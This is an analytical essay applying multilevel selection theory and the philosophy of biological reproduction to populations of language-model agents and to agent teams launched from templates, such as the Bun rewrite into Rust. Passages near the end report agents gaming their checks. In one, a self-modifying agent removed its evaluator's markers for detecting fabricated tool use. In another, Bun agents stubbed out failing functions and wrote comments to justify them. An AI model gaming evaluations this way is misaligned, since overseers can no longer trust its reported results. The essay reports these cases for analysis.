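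Small groups halve the loss but do not reverse it. With random regrouping, agents that always contribute can keep their share of the population only if they get back at least as much as they put in, which in this game requires groups of two. Chance in how groups form cannot by itself explain why group-minded users kept 40 percent of the population.

But the strategies in the simulation could react to the other members, which changes the calculation. Gemini's group-minded strategies came closest to a strict rule of contributing in the first round, then contributing only if all three others did so in the previous round. Suppose half the agents follow this rule for 20 rounds and the rest never contribute.

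| Rule-followers in the group | Share of groups | Payoff of a rule-follower | Payoff of a keeper | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | – | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25% | 19.5 | 20.5 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 20 | 21 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 20.5 | 21.5 | 20.75 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 40 | – | 40 |

Rule-followers still earn less than keepers in every mixed group, but only by one unit over 20 rounds, because they stop contributing after the first round. Groups of only rule-followers earn about twice as much as any other group. Selection between groups now raises the share of rule-followers by about three percentage points, and selection within groups lowers it by a little under one, so the share rises from 50 to about 52 percent. Nearly all of the gain comes from one group in sixteen. The simulation's own copying rule selects less strongly and would raise the share by about half a point per generation.

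The rule works only if enough agents already follow it. In groups of four, rule-followers gain when they make up more than about 30 percent of the population. In groups of 64, where one keeper can stop everyone else from contributing, they would need to make up about 95 percent. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies were more lenient and came closer to contributing whenever at least one other member had. These strategies lose more to selfish members, which may be why Gemini's was the most common group-minded type in the public goods game, at 17 percent, compared with 13 percent for Claude's and 9 percent for GPT's.

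In this calculation, the direction of selection depends on what each type earns on average over all the groups it joins. Extra games make that average more reliable without changing it. Willis and colleagues limited each agent to four games per generation because they thought that selection between groups acts on lucky and unlucky draws of members, which more games would average out. When they varied the number of games, the results hardly changed, although they did depend on how strongly payoffs influenced copying.

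In the collective-risk game, a group of four needs two contributors and earns the most when it has exactly two. Its members then average 2.5 units a round, compared with 2 when all four contribute, because two of the four contributions are wasted. In the group with two contributors, each contributor earns 2 and each member who doesn't contribute earns 3. Willis and colleagues found that group-minded strategies contributed too often in this game, so a selfish agent could join them and earn more without endangering the benefit. That probably explains why small groups protected the group-minded attitude so poorly here.

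### One table or several

Small groups favour cooperation only if there are other groups to compare them with. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the group size at six and varied the population size. Each player starts with 40 units. The game has ten rounds, and in each one a player can pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a common target of 120. If the group falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability, called the risk. Each player ran on one of five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5.

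The researchers recorded games in which all six players used the same model, and games in which two models shared the six seats, covering every pair of models and every way of dividing the seats. They then used the average payoffs to calculate what would happen if agents copied the models of agents with higher payoffs. The population was a single table of six in one version and 30 agents who met at random, overlapping tables in the other.

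With one table, copying favoured Qwen3, the model that contributed least relative to its tablemates. At a risk of 0.9, tables would reach the target in 47 percent of games if each model played as often as selection favoured it, and in 76 percent if someone picked the model at random. With 30 agents, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and Gemini's own tables nearly always reached the target.

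Qwen3 usually contributed 2 units a round until the last round and then nothing. If one Qwen3 agent played this way with five Gemini agents who each contributed exactly 2 units every round, the pool would end at 118, two units short of the target. At a risk of 0.9, each Gemini agent would keep on average a tenth of its remaining 20 units, or 2.0, and the Qwen3 agent a tenth of its 22, or 2.2. If the Qwen3 agent had contributed the last 2 units, everyone would have kept 20. Withholding them lowers its own expected payoff by almost 18 units but still leaves it with the highest expected payoff in the group.

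When the whole population plays at that table, an agent can compare itself only with its tablemates, so copying favours Qwen3. The term for selection between groups in Price's equation is a covariance across groups, which is zero when there is only one group.

Adding a seventh agent changes the comparison. If one of the seven runs Qwen3 and the other six run Gemini, a Gemini agent plays with five of the other six, so one time in six it plays without Qwen3 and keeps all of its 20 units. It averages 5.0, while the Qwen3 agent still gets 2.2. Huynh and colleagues found that selection switches from favoring Qwen3 to favoring Gemini at seven or eight agents. In this simplified case, Gemini loses this protection once two of the seven agents run Qwen3, because every group of six then includes at least one of them. But the first Qwen3 agent arrives alone, so its disadvantage is greatest at the start.

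These results depend on the conditions. At low risk, Qwen3 won in both populations. Strengthening selection or enlarging the population further did not change the winners, but weakening selection or removing one of the candidate models did.

### Competition without copying

Groups can compete without any selection between them. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) split six agents running the same model into two teams of three. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experiment tested a theory that repeated encounters and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone.

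The agents played three kinds of tournament. In the first, all six played one another without teams and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, they played only members of the other team and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, the combined version, they played both teammates and opponents and tried to do well on both scores. The researchers ran each version five times per model, and the table shows the share of moves that were cooperative.

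| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined version. Most of the increase came from matches between teammates, and the tournaments with team competition alone had no such matches. The instructions also differed, since only the agents in teams had a team score to raise. The experiment shows that language models respond to a team goal and to teammates. It does not show that competition between teams would make cooperative agents more common.

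Selection between the teams would require the better team's agents to replace the other team's agents, but the experiment had no copying step. Tonini and Galke did not compare the teams' scores, because agents could leave matches early and so played different numbers of rounds. A team's success therefore did not affect either of the two fitness counts. Adding a copying step would not have helped much, because chance has a large effect on the outcome when only two groups compete.

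### Selection or a bias in the copying

When a language model writes the new agents' instructions, a trait can spread because the model tends to add it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game about giving. The higher-scoring half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. They acknowledged that a bias in how the models rewrote strategies could have caused these changes.

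Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the missing control, a population of 20 agents with no groups. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given before each task. For 25 rounds they multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers, earning 100 units of currency for any answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged them one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. No agent received information about payments or its own results.

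In the neutral version, no agent gained or lost anything. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran every version ten times.

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
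| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

When the second-kind version of Price's equation is applied to single agents instead of groups, its covariance term measures selection and its transmission term measures any bias in copying. In the neutral runs, the researchers choose parents and removals at random, so the covariance is zero on average and a steady change must come from copying.

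Compared with the neutral runs, charges had the larger effect on accuracy, which ended 57 points lower with charges and 27 points higher with fines. Measured from the first round, fines seem to have had the larger effect, since accuracy rose 57 points with fines and fell 27 with charges. The two comparisons differ because accuracy also rose in the neutral runs. That rise could be chance, since it was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The neutral runs also had more prompt rewrites, two a round against 0.74 in the market with fines, so they probably overstate how much rewriting alone would have raised accuracy in that market. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the rise in tokens under fines, which did not differ significantly from the neutral runs.

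Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nobody charged or rewarded agents for it. Selection for short answers also removed correct ones, because agents that wrote out their working were more often right. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founding prompt. Selection among the market's members made the market almost useless to its customers, much as selection within Wade's control populations reduced their numbers.

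A neutral baseline sometimes requires no extra runs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated populations of twelve agents that played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, using aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies that four recent models had written. Agents copied one another based on payoff until one attitude had taken over. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, which is 67 percent for eight aggressive agents in twelve. From that start, and with occasional random errors in the moves, the aggressive attitude took over in up to 77 percent of runs, 10 points above chance. With GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies and the plainest prompt, it took over in 52 percent, so selection there worked against it.

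Starting from equal numbers, cooperation was the most frequent winner in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this appears to conflict with the results of Willis and colleagues, and leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains the difference. Group size may also matter, because a player who defects in a pair has only one partner, who can retaliate directly.

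### Is imitation reproduction?

The simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study look at what others earn and change their own settings. They have no offspring, and most people would call this learning. One could therefore object that the study describes how opinions about AI products spread, and that words such as "selection" and "fitness" are only metaphors.

The reply is that selection requires some variants to leave more copies than others, by whatever means. Lewontin's conditions already allow for cultural inheritance. Suppose 100 users have a certain combination of model and attitude. During one generation, ten abandon it and 20 others adopt it. The combination now has 110 users, so its fitness is 1.1, although nobody was born or died. Price's equation requires only a record of which present settings derive from which earlier ones. The objection hardly arises in Pilgrim and colleagues'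 market, because no agent or user learns anything, and copies of other agents replace those that disappear.

Part of the objection still holds, because successful strategies are not inherited. A user who copies a successful neighbour gets the neighbour's model and attitude, but the new strategy is drawn at random from the 512 that the model wrote with that attitude. Selection can therefore only choose among the six combinations of model and attitude, or among the five models in Huynh and colleagues' calculation, and it stops improving the population once the best combination is common. Pilgrim and colleagues' prompts can accumulate changes, because each copy is a rewrite of one particular prompt. Their runs produced 1,751 different prompts from one original.

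Real users would also copy for reasons other than payoff. Willis and colleagues, who present their results as indications of risk rather than forecasts, left out brand loyalty and switching costs. These factors would weaken selection or change its direction, but it would still be selection if some settings spread at the expense of others because of differences between them.

### Whether any group has offspring

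A group has offspring only if a later group can be traced back to it. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, a group lasts for one game. Its members play in other groups during the same generation, and the next generation's groups draw on the whole population. The groups' payoffs can be compared, as in the tables above, but the groups have no offspring. The relevant measure is therefore collective fitness 1. Payoff is only a stand-in for it, since fitness itself is the number of copies.

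Huynh and colleagues' larger population works in the same way. Their single table of six persists while copies of one member's model replace another's, much as an aspen grove replaces its stems, but it founds no other table. Tonini and Galke's teams also persist, but neither the teams nor their members leave copies.

Pilgrim and colleagues' 20 agents form no groups smaller than the market. The ten runs of each market could count as ten groups, and they ended up different from one another, but the researchers never used a successful run to start new ones. The same is true of Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 runs of each population. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, prompts replicate and mutate for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents linked in networks. Cooperation persisted, though its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network. Each agent has its own set of neighbours, and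 these sets overlap, so there may be no separate groups to count.

Huynh and colleagues also cite a study by Celiktemel and others (2026) in which prompts collapsed into defection under selection among individuals and stayed prosocial under group selection. This group selection could use either count of fitness, depending on whether the successful groups' prompts go into a migrant pool or a propagule pool.

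In the worked example, groups made up entirely of rule-followers earned about twice as much as the others. Random regrouping then scattered their members' copies across the whole population, so the share of such groups rose only from 6.25 to about 7.4 percent. It rose at all because rule-followers had become slightly more common overall.

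## An agent team launched from a template: what counts as its offspring?

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, every group dissolved after one game, so no group could have offspring. An agent team with a stored template could have offspring, because people can launch the template again or copy it. Whether a particular team has offspring depends on what people kept from the team and what they did with that material afterwards. There is a detailed record of what people kept from a software project in May 2026.

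### The teams that rewrote Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust.

The agents worked in groups of four. One agent wrote or corrected code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and the last applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning. At the peak, 16 groups (64 agents) ran at once, spread over four working copies of the project.

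Sumner used about 50 "dynamic workflows" to run the groups over eleven days. Anthropic describes a dynamic workflow as a script that starts many agents, gives each a prompt and passes results between them. Claude writes the script from a user's description of the job. Different workflows drew up a translation guide, translated 1,448 files, fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, and worked through the failing tests. So most of the 50 were different teams for different stages, not copies of one another.

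The translated code, two reference files and the scripts outlasted the agents. The code passed Bun's tests on all six platforms before Sumner adopted it, though he later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. One reference file was a guide to matching Zig patterns with Rust ones, which came out of about three hours of conversation with Claude. The other was a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The scripts survived because Anthropic's software writes the script of every run to a file and lets the user save it as a command. Sumner does not say whether he saved any of the scripts for reuse or whether anyone launched them again.

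The code has spread. The programmer Simon Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun, which Willison (2026) took as convincing evidence that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version. But the code is the team's product, like the eggs of Muir's caged hens, and it neither contains nor starts any agents. Counted in members, the operation grew to 64 agents and fell to zero when the job ended. Its success in offspring groups is the number of later teams whose templates derive from its scripts, which may be zero.

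The scripts also changed while they ran. About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the project began to shelve, restore and erase one another's unsaved work, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the script to forbid the commands responsible. Throughout, when agents produced bad code, he changed the process that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. Unlike a correction by hand, which repairs one file, a change to the script affects every agent that starts from it afterwards, including those in later teams.

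### Tests for reproduction by a group

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts with the everyday idea of reproduction, in which particular existing individuals bring about a new individual of broadly the same kind as themselves. This excludes growth, things that appear without definite parents, and waste or artefacts such as the Bun code.

Reproduction is harder to identify in groups. When a herd of buffalo grows and then splits, one could say that the herd has reproduced or that only the buffalo have. Anyone who gives the second answer has to explain why a human birth is not merely the reproduction of cells. Godfrey-Smith responds by asking how close a group's reproduction comes to the clearest cases on three features that vary by degree. A bottleneck is a narrowing between generations, often to a single cell. A germ line is a division between the parts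 that reproduce and the parts that only support them. Integration is how far the parts depend on one another and work as a whole.

| | *Volvox* colony | Buffalo herd | Bun team, if someone launched it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | One cell | None, since half a herd may leave | A script and perhaps some notes |
| Germ line | A few reproductive cells | None, since most animals can breed | The script passes on, and the agents do not |
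| Integration | High | Low | High inside each group of four, low between groups |

The team's bottleneck is tight, because the agents read and wrote billions of tokens during the work but a new team would start from a few pages. One altered line in those pages can affect the whole new team, as a mutation in a fertilised egg can affect the whole organism. A bottleneck also limits selection inside the group by making its members alike, as in snowflake yeast. Ryan, in *Evolution of genetic bottleneck*, expects the link between traits and fitness to weaken among members and strengthen among groups as a bottleneck evolves. The agents in a team differ because the script assigns them different roles. But no agent can leave more agents like itself to the next team unless someone changes the script, so an agent that serves itself at the team's expense cannot take over the lineage.

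The grape variety Pinot meunier passes on a mixture of this kind intact. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for hundreds of years. Its outer cell layer carries a mutation that the layers beneath lack, and each cutting includes all the layers. An outer cell in a French vineyard is therefore more closely related to outer cells in New Zealand than to the inner cells beside it. Similarly, the reviewer's prompt in a copied team descends from the parent team's reviewer prompt, not from the writer's prompt beside it. Copying the whole template keeps the roles in proportion, whereas the communities of red and blue cells could do this only after their interactions had evolved.

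The germ line is less isolated than the table suggests. In mammals, the cells that will become eggs and sperm separate early from the rest, so changes to the other cells are not inherited. But in an oak, a mutation in a growing branch can reach that branch's pollen. If agents can write to the memory or edit the template, their team resembles the oak, because changes made during the work can reach the next team.

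Integration is the weakest of the three. Some sea anemones form mats in which certain members reproduce and others fight neighbouring colonies, but individuals interact only locally. In *Philosophy of Biology* (2018), Godfrey-Smith places such colonies between true organisms and loose aggregations like a school of fish. Similarly, in Sumner's operation, a writer and its reviewers depended closely on each other, while separate groups of four interacted mainly through shared files.

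### Who does the copying

Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Reproduction, symbiosis, and the eukaryotic cell*, distinguishes three kinds of reproduction. A bacterium divides using its own machinery. A *Volvox* colony reproduces through parts that can themselves reproduce. A virus depends on a cell's machinery to make new viruses, which Godfrey-Smith calls scaffolded reproduction. Agent teams also reproduce in this third way, because people and their software copy and launch the templates. This scaffolding does more than the ecological scaffold of the bacterial mats. Reeds or vials keep the mats apart and give their cells places to spread to, but the cells still copy themselves.

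The philosopher James Griesemer defines reproduction more strictly, as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". Material overlap means that offspring are made partly of matter that was once in the parent, as a daughter cell is. Developmental capacity means that offspring must change over their lives to become able to reproduce.

A copied template fails the requirement of overlap, since it is a new pattern of charges on a different disk. Godfrey-Smith thinks the requirement is too narrow for a theory of evolution. Viruses such as HIV evolve, even though the infected cell makes the new virus from the cell's own materials. He also doubts that viruses develop in any useful sense. He asks instead that we know who came from whom and roughly where one individual ends and another begins.

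I think Godfrey-Smith's test is better for counting fitness, because none of Lewontin's three conditions depends on which disk holds the template file. But Griesemer's requirement does draw attention to what the simpler test leaves out, namely everything a new team needs besides its template. In *Reproduction in Complex Life Cycles* (2022), he extends his account to "hybrid reproducers" whose development has a scaffold. One could treat a template, the model that runs it and the engineer who launches it as such a hybrid. The template would then be only one contributor, and a change in the model or the engineer could make an exact copy behave differently from its parent.

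### Four ways to get more agents or more teams

Suppose one team of four agents is running. Four events could follow, and they affect the two counts differently.

| Event | Agents now running | Teams now running | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone launches the template again | 8 | 2 | The template has a new team |
| Someone copies the team with its memory | 8 | 2 | The old team has an offspring team |
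| The team splits into two pairs | 4 | 2 | Two offspring teams, if each pair can do the work |
| The agents start four helpers | 8 | 1 | The team has grown |

A copied team looks the same as one that has started helpers if we count agents, and the same as one that has split if we count teams.

In Claude Code, a user can save the script of a successful run as a template and launch it later by name. The original run is the parent. If the user launches the unchanged template ten times, that run has ten offspring, all siblings. None of them has offspring of its own unless something from it, such as an edited script, reaches a later team. A user who likes the result of the fifth launch may launch the template more often, but the fifth team contributes nothing to the content of the sixth. It is therefore simpler to credit fitness to the template and treat each launch as a trial of it.

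Ten identical teams count as ten separate teams. The biologist Daniel Janzen's view of dandelions would imply that they are one team in ten places. Dandelions make seeds without fertilisation, and Janzen regarded all the plants descended from one fertilised egg as a single scattered individual. Godfrey-Smith replies that by this rule a bacterium that divided without mutating would have grown, not reproduced, and most viruses could not reproduce.

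Resuming a stopped run continues the same team rather than making a new one. Suppose a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order, and B fails. When the user relaunches the run, the software reuses A's saved result and runs B, C and D again. Most of the agents are new, but the run continues the old job with part of the old work, much as an aspen clone continues while its stems are replaced. If the user instead runs the same script in a fresh session with no saved results, that is a new run. A relaunch can therefore count as either survival or reproduction, depending on whether it reuses saved results.

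If a team is copied with its memory, the offspring receives both the parent's instructions and what the parent learned. Suppose another engineer takes Sumner's scripts and both reference files to translate a different Zig program. The guide to matching the two languages would probably help from the first hour. The table of Bun's data would be useless or misleading, because it describes a different program. A copy with memory resembles its parent more closely, but the added similarities may not matter for the new job.

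**A team can split in two**, as in the buffalo case, and the outcome depends on which agents go into each half. If a team has two writers and six reviewers, putting one writer and three reviewers in each half leaves two working teams. Putting both writers in the same half leaves one team of two writers and two reviewers, which can still work, and another of four reviewers with nothing to review.

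Sumner split the translation among four working copies of the project, each with 16 agents. Each group ran the same loop and could have carried on alone. However, he merged all four groups' work into one program and never kept one group while discarding another, so they were closer to branches of one tree than to competing offspring. They would have become competitors if he had compared their results and started the next stage only from the best group's instructions.

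Starting a helper adds a member to the team, as a new body cell adds to a *Volvox* colony. The helper usually receives a narrow prompt, returns a result and stops. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*, a workflow script can choose which model each helper uses and whether it works in its own copy of the files. When an agent's output stalls, the software restarts it from the same prompt, which replaces a member. An agent that starts helpers would produce an offspring team only if it launched a working copy of the whole team that could continue without the original.

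A fifth event falls between copying and change. An engineer with five teams could overwrite the worst team's template with a copy of the best one's. There would still be five teams, but the best template would have two successors and the worst would have none. Godfrey-Smith doubts that similar cases count as reproduction. A prion, for example, is a misfolded protein that makes existing proteins fold the same way, rather than producing new ones. To measure selection among templates, however, it is enough to record which instructions came from which, as it was in Willis and colleagues' simulation, where users copied one another's settings.

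### How closely do copies resemble their parents?

Suppose an engineer scores five teams on a test and then copies each team. The engineer launches each copy many times on the same test and averages its scores, so that luck in the copies' scores cancels out.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Team 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Copies' score | 52 | 56 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 60 |

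A parent that scores ten points more has copies that score four points more, so the slope, which is the collective-level heritability, is 0.4. If the engineer keeps only the two best parents, teams 4 and 5, their average is 75, which is 15 points above the average of all five. The breeder's equation predicts that their copies will average 0.4 × 15 = 6 points above that overall average, or 66, and they do.

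The copies of the best team score 12 points below it even if the copying was perfect, because a score is partly luck. Suppose each team attempts 20 tasks drawn at random and has about a 60 percent chance of passing each one. Luck alone then gives the scores a variance of about 120, or a standard deviation of 11 points. The five parents' scores have a variance of 200. If luck accounts for 120 of that, lasting differences between the teams account for the other 80, or 0.4 of the total.

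An engineer could raise the slope by testing each parent more than once. With four rounds of 20 tasks, the variance from luck falls to 30, and lasting differences make up 80 of the total 110, or 0.73. Retesting makes the scores a better guide to which templates to copy, though it doesn't improve the templates themselves.

Heritability can also be zero when copying is perfect. Suppose all five teams come from one template, use one model and score 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75. These scores differ only by luck, so the copies of every team average 60. An engineer who keeps the best two has selected two lucky runs of the same template. Heritability depends on how much the groups' inherited traits differ, as well as on how accurately they are copied. This is also why the measured heritability of snowflake yeast depended so much on the choice of strains. For selection to have an effect, someone has to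 vary the roles, prompts, tools or models before copying.

The circumstances of the copies matter too. The next table keeps the same five parents and changes what happens between parent and copy.

| Change between parents and copies | Copies of teams 1 to 5 | Slope | Average of all copies | Average of copies of the best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52, 56, 60, 64, 68 | 0.4 | 60 | 66 |
| Harder tasks | 42, 46, 50, 54, 58 | 0.4 | 50 | 56 |
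| A model update that helps weak teams most | 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 | 0.2 | 70 | 73 |
| Copies also inherit useful notes | 44, 52, 60, 68, 76 | 0.8 | 60 | 72 |

In this example, harder tasks lower every score by ten points but leave the slope unchanged. Selection still adds six points, although the chosen copies score lower than the average parent did. But if the parents fixed bugs and the copies write documentation, copies of the best parents may do no better than other copies, and the slope could fall to zero or below.

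The model update gives the highest scores and the least inheritance. A template usually names a model and does not contain its weights, so the company that supplies the model can change how every copy behaves. Detailed instructions that helped a weak model avoid mistakes may stop mattering when the model no longer makes them, and the teams become more alike. The chosen copies score 73 against the original average of 60, but ten of those 13 points come from the update rather than the choice of parents.

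Notes can raise the slope by making lucky discoveries heritable. Suppose a team happens to find a quick way to test its code. If an agent writes the trick into the team's memory, the team's copies start with it. Otherwise the trick disappears when the agent that has it in context stops, and the copies do no better than before. But two copies that work on different jobs for a month will gather different notes and resemble each other less, and five teams that all read one shared file will lose some of the differences between them.

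These scores are invented, and the project that opened this section does not supply real ones. Sumner ran one job once, with scripts that changed as they ran, and reports no comparison between a team and its copy. Even a simple measurement would need many teams. With five parent teams and a single launch of each copy, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.41, as large as the slope. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 84 parent teams with the same spread of scores. Launching each template many times would reduce the number of parent teams needed. It would also show how consistently identical teams perform, which we need to know before we can say how much of a good score a copy should inherit.

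### Passing on what a team has learned

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare selection with inherited learning in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses one of two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody, and only those who chose it leave offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all chose the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time the other one succeeded.

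If a fraction f choose the first action instead, the lineage loses some growth per generation, measured on a logarithmic scale:

loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao let p change from 0.4 to 0.6. At that point only one individual in 10,000 has the new best behavior, f = 0.6, and the rest remain at f = 0.4 and lose 0.081 per generation. Lo and Zhao then ask how many generations the population takes, under each of three mechanisms, to reduce its loss to one percent of that.

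| Mechanism | What can change | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only the shares of the two lineages | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The maladapted lineage also closes 10 percent of its gap by learning each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement | 22 |
| Agent-directed | The maladapted lineage also tries a variant of itself each generation, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

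Selection is slow mainly because the better lineage starts out so rare. At an average advantage of 0.081 per generation, it needs about 114 generations to become as common as the other. The loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a loss of one percent means a tenth of the gap remains. A lineage that closes 10 percent of its gap each generation reaches that point after 22 generations, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. Learning can also work when nobody starts with the right behaviour, whereas selection in this model can only spread behaviour that already exists.

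Whether inherited learning is faster than selection alone depends on how well the lineage learns. If the lineage closes only one percent of the gap per generation, inherited learning takes 223 generations, which is slower than selection alone. Trying more variants per generation helps less and less. Five variants reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and ten reduce it only to 3.9.

The model describes lineages of individuals, not groups. To apply it to agent teams, one has to treat the whole team as the individual, its template as the inherited behaviour, and one round of revising and relaunching as a generation. Sumner's changes to his scripts then fit the Lamarckian mechanism. When the agents ran into a problem, he had Claude add a rule, and every agent started from the revised script inherited it, without any team having to fail and be replaced by a better one.

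Inherited learning also weakens selection among teams, because the maladapted lineage becomes more like the adapted one as it improves. In the example, the adapted lineage's advantage falls from 0.081 to roughly a hundredth of that after 22 generations. Similarly, if a company's teams all learned quickly from the same feedback, they would improve, and the company would gain less and less by choosing between them.

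Lo and Zhao assume in all of this that learning moves in the right direction. They also model a case in which an evaluator steers the lineage towards the wrong target. The lineage then improves just as fast by the evaluator's measure, and more variants bring it to the wrong behaviour sooner. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which agents modify their own code. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluator used to detect fabricated tool use.

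The Bun project had a milder case. Sumner asked for code that compiled, and some agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Someone who chose which teams to copy by counting their remaining errors would have copied that habit too. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

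If nobody notices such an error, selection on real results can still correct it in the model, but slowly. Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.5 when the best behaviour is 0.6. The learning lineage settles at 0.5, where it loses about 0.020 per generation, a quarter of its original loss. The lineage with the right behaviour gains on it at that rate and, starting from one individual in 10,000, needs roughly 450 generations to catch up. The correction also requires that lineage to exist, and a company that had replaced all its teams with copies of the highest-scoring template would have no other lineage left.

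## Members shared between groups: squid bacteria, biofilms and AI agents

When someone copies a whole team from its template, the new team's whole design comes from one parent. In many living groups, however, members arrive from several places or the boundaries between groups are unclear, so it is hard to say which group a member's success should count towards. AI teams have the same problem when one helper agent works for several teams.

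### A squid and its light

The Hawaiian bobtail squid carries luminous bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, in an internal organ. The squid is active at night, when the light shines downwards and hides its outline from predators below. *Quorum Sensing in the Squid-Vibrio Symbiosis* explains that each generation of young squid takes up the bacteria from seawater, and that only certain strains can colonise the organ. Adults expel 90 to 95 percent of the organ's contents every dawn. In laboratory tests, young squid acquired the bacteria from the water of Kāne‘ohe Bay, where squid live, but not from water offshore. According to *Lighting the way*, a review of research on the bacterium, biologists think that the adults supply the bay with bacteria for the next generation.

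A young squid's bacteria may therefore come from its mother, from unrelated neighbours or from cells whose ancestors had not been inside a squid for many generations. Squid and bacteria have separate lines of descent, but the pair has no joint line. Pea aphids do form joint lines with their *Buchnera* bacteria. Molter explains in *Bivalent Selection and Graded Darwinian Individuality* that aphids pack the bacteria into their gametes, so parent pairs produce offspring pairs.

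Without a joint line of descent, the number of offspring credited to each squid-bacteria pair depends on whether we trace the squid or the bacteria. Suppose squid P has three young and squid Q has one, but Q releases more bacteria, which colonise three of the four young, while P's colonise the other. Tracing the squid gives P three offspring pairs and Q one, while tracing the bacteria gives P one and Q three. Adding the two counts gives eight offspring pairs, although only four exist.

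Hazelwood (2025), in *Beanbag Holobionts*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's general objection to such cases, "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all". He also discusses a reply by Veigl, Suárez and Stencel, who think that a trait such as the glow can be inherited if the partners re-create it in each generation, wherever they come from. Hazelwood rejects this, because without lines of descent no lineage can be fitter than another. But he notes that some philosophers use "natural selection" to mean any change in how common a trait is, if the change results from the trait's fitness. In that sense, the squid and its bacteria could be a unit of selection. A biologist could then record whether brighter pairs become more common, but still couldn't say how many offspring a particular pair had.

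### Biofilms with hundreds of parents

A biofilm is a community of microbes that live on a surface in slime they produce. Dental plaque, for example, is a biofilm with hundreds of bacterial species. In *Rethinking evolutionary individuality*, Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2015) argue that many, but not all, multispecies biofilms are good candidates for evolutionary individuals, meaning units that meet Lewontin's three conditions. The slime holds the cells together, traps food and keeps out antibiotics. In plaque, some species attach to the surface, and others link them to species that arrive later and could not otherwise bind. Bacteria in biofilms also pass genes directly to one another about a thousand times as often as free-floating bacteria do.

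Ereshefsky and Pedroso accept that a new biofilm can have dozens or hundreds of parents, because cells from many places settle together. They think this complicated network of parents and offspring is good enough if biofilms pass on their traits faithfully. They rely on the philosopher David Hull's idea of an interactor, a thing that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so affects which genes or cells leave more copies. An interactor doesn't need a single parent or a bottleneck.

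Clarke (2016), in *Levels of selection in biofilms*, replies that multispecies biofilms barely meet Lewontin's conditions. They are hard to count, she says, since nobody can say how many there are in a mouth or on the ocean floor. Her main objection is about heredity. Ereshefsky and Pedroso list traits that appear in biofilm after biofilm, such as slime and chemical signalling, but selection can act only on traits that differ between biofilms. A new trait that helps one biofilm will usually lose its advantage when the cells that carry it settle among different species. If it keeps its advantage whatever species surround them, as antibiotic resistance might, Clarke would call it a trait of the cells rather than of the biofilm.

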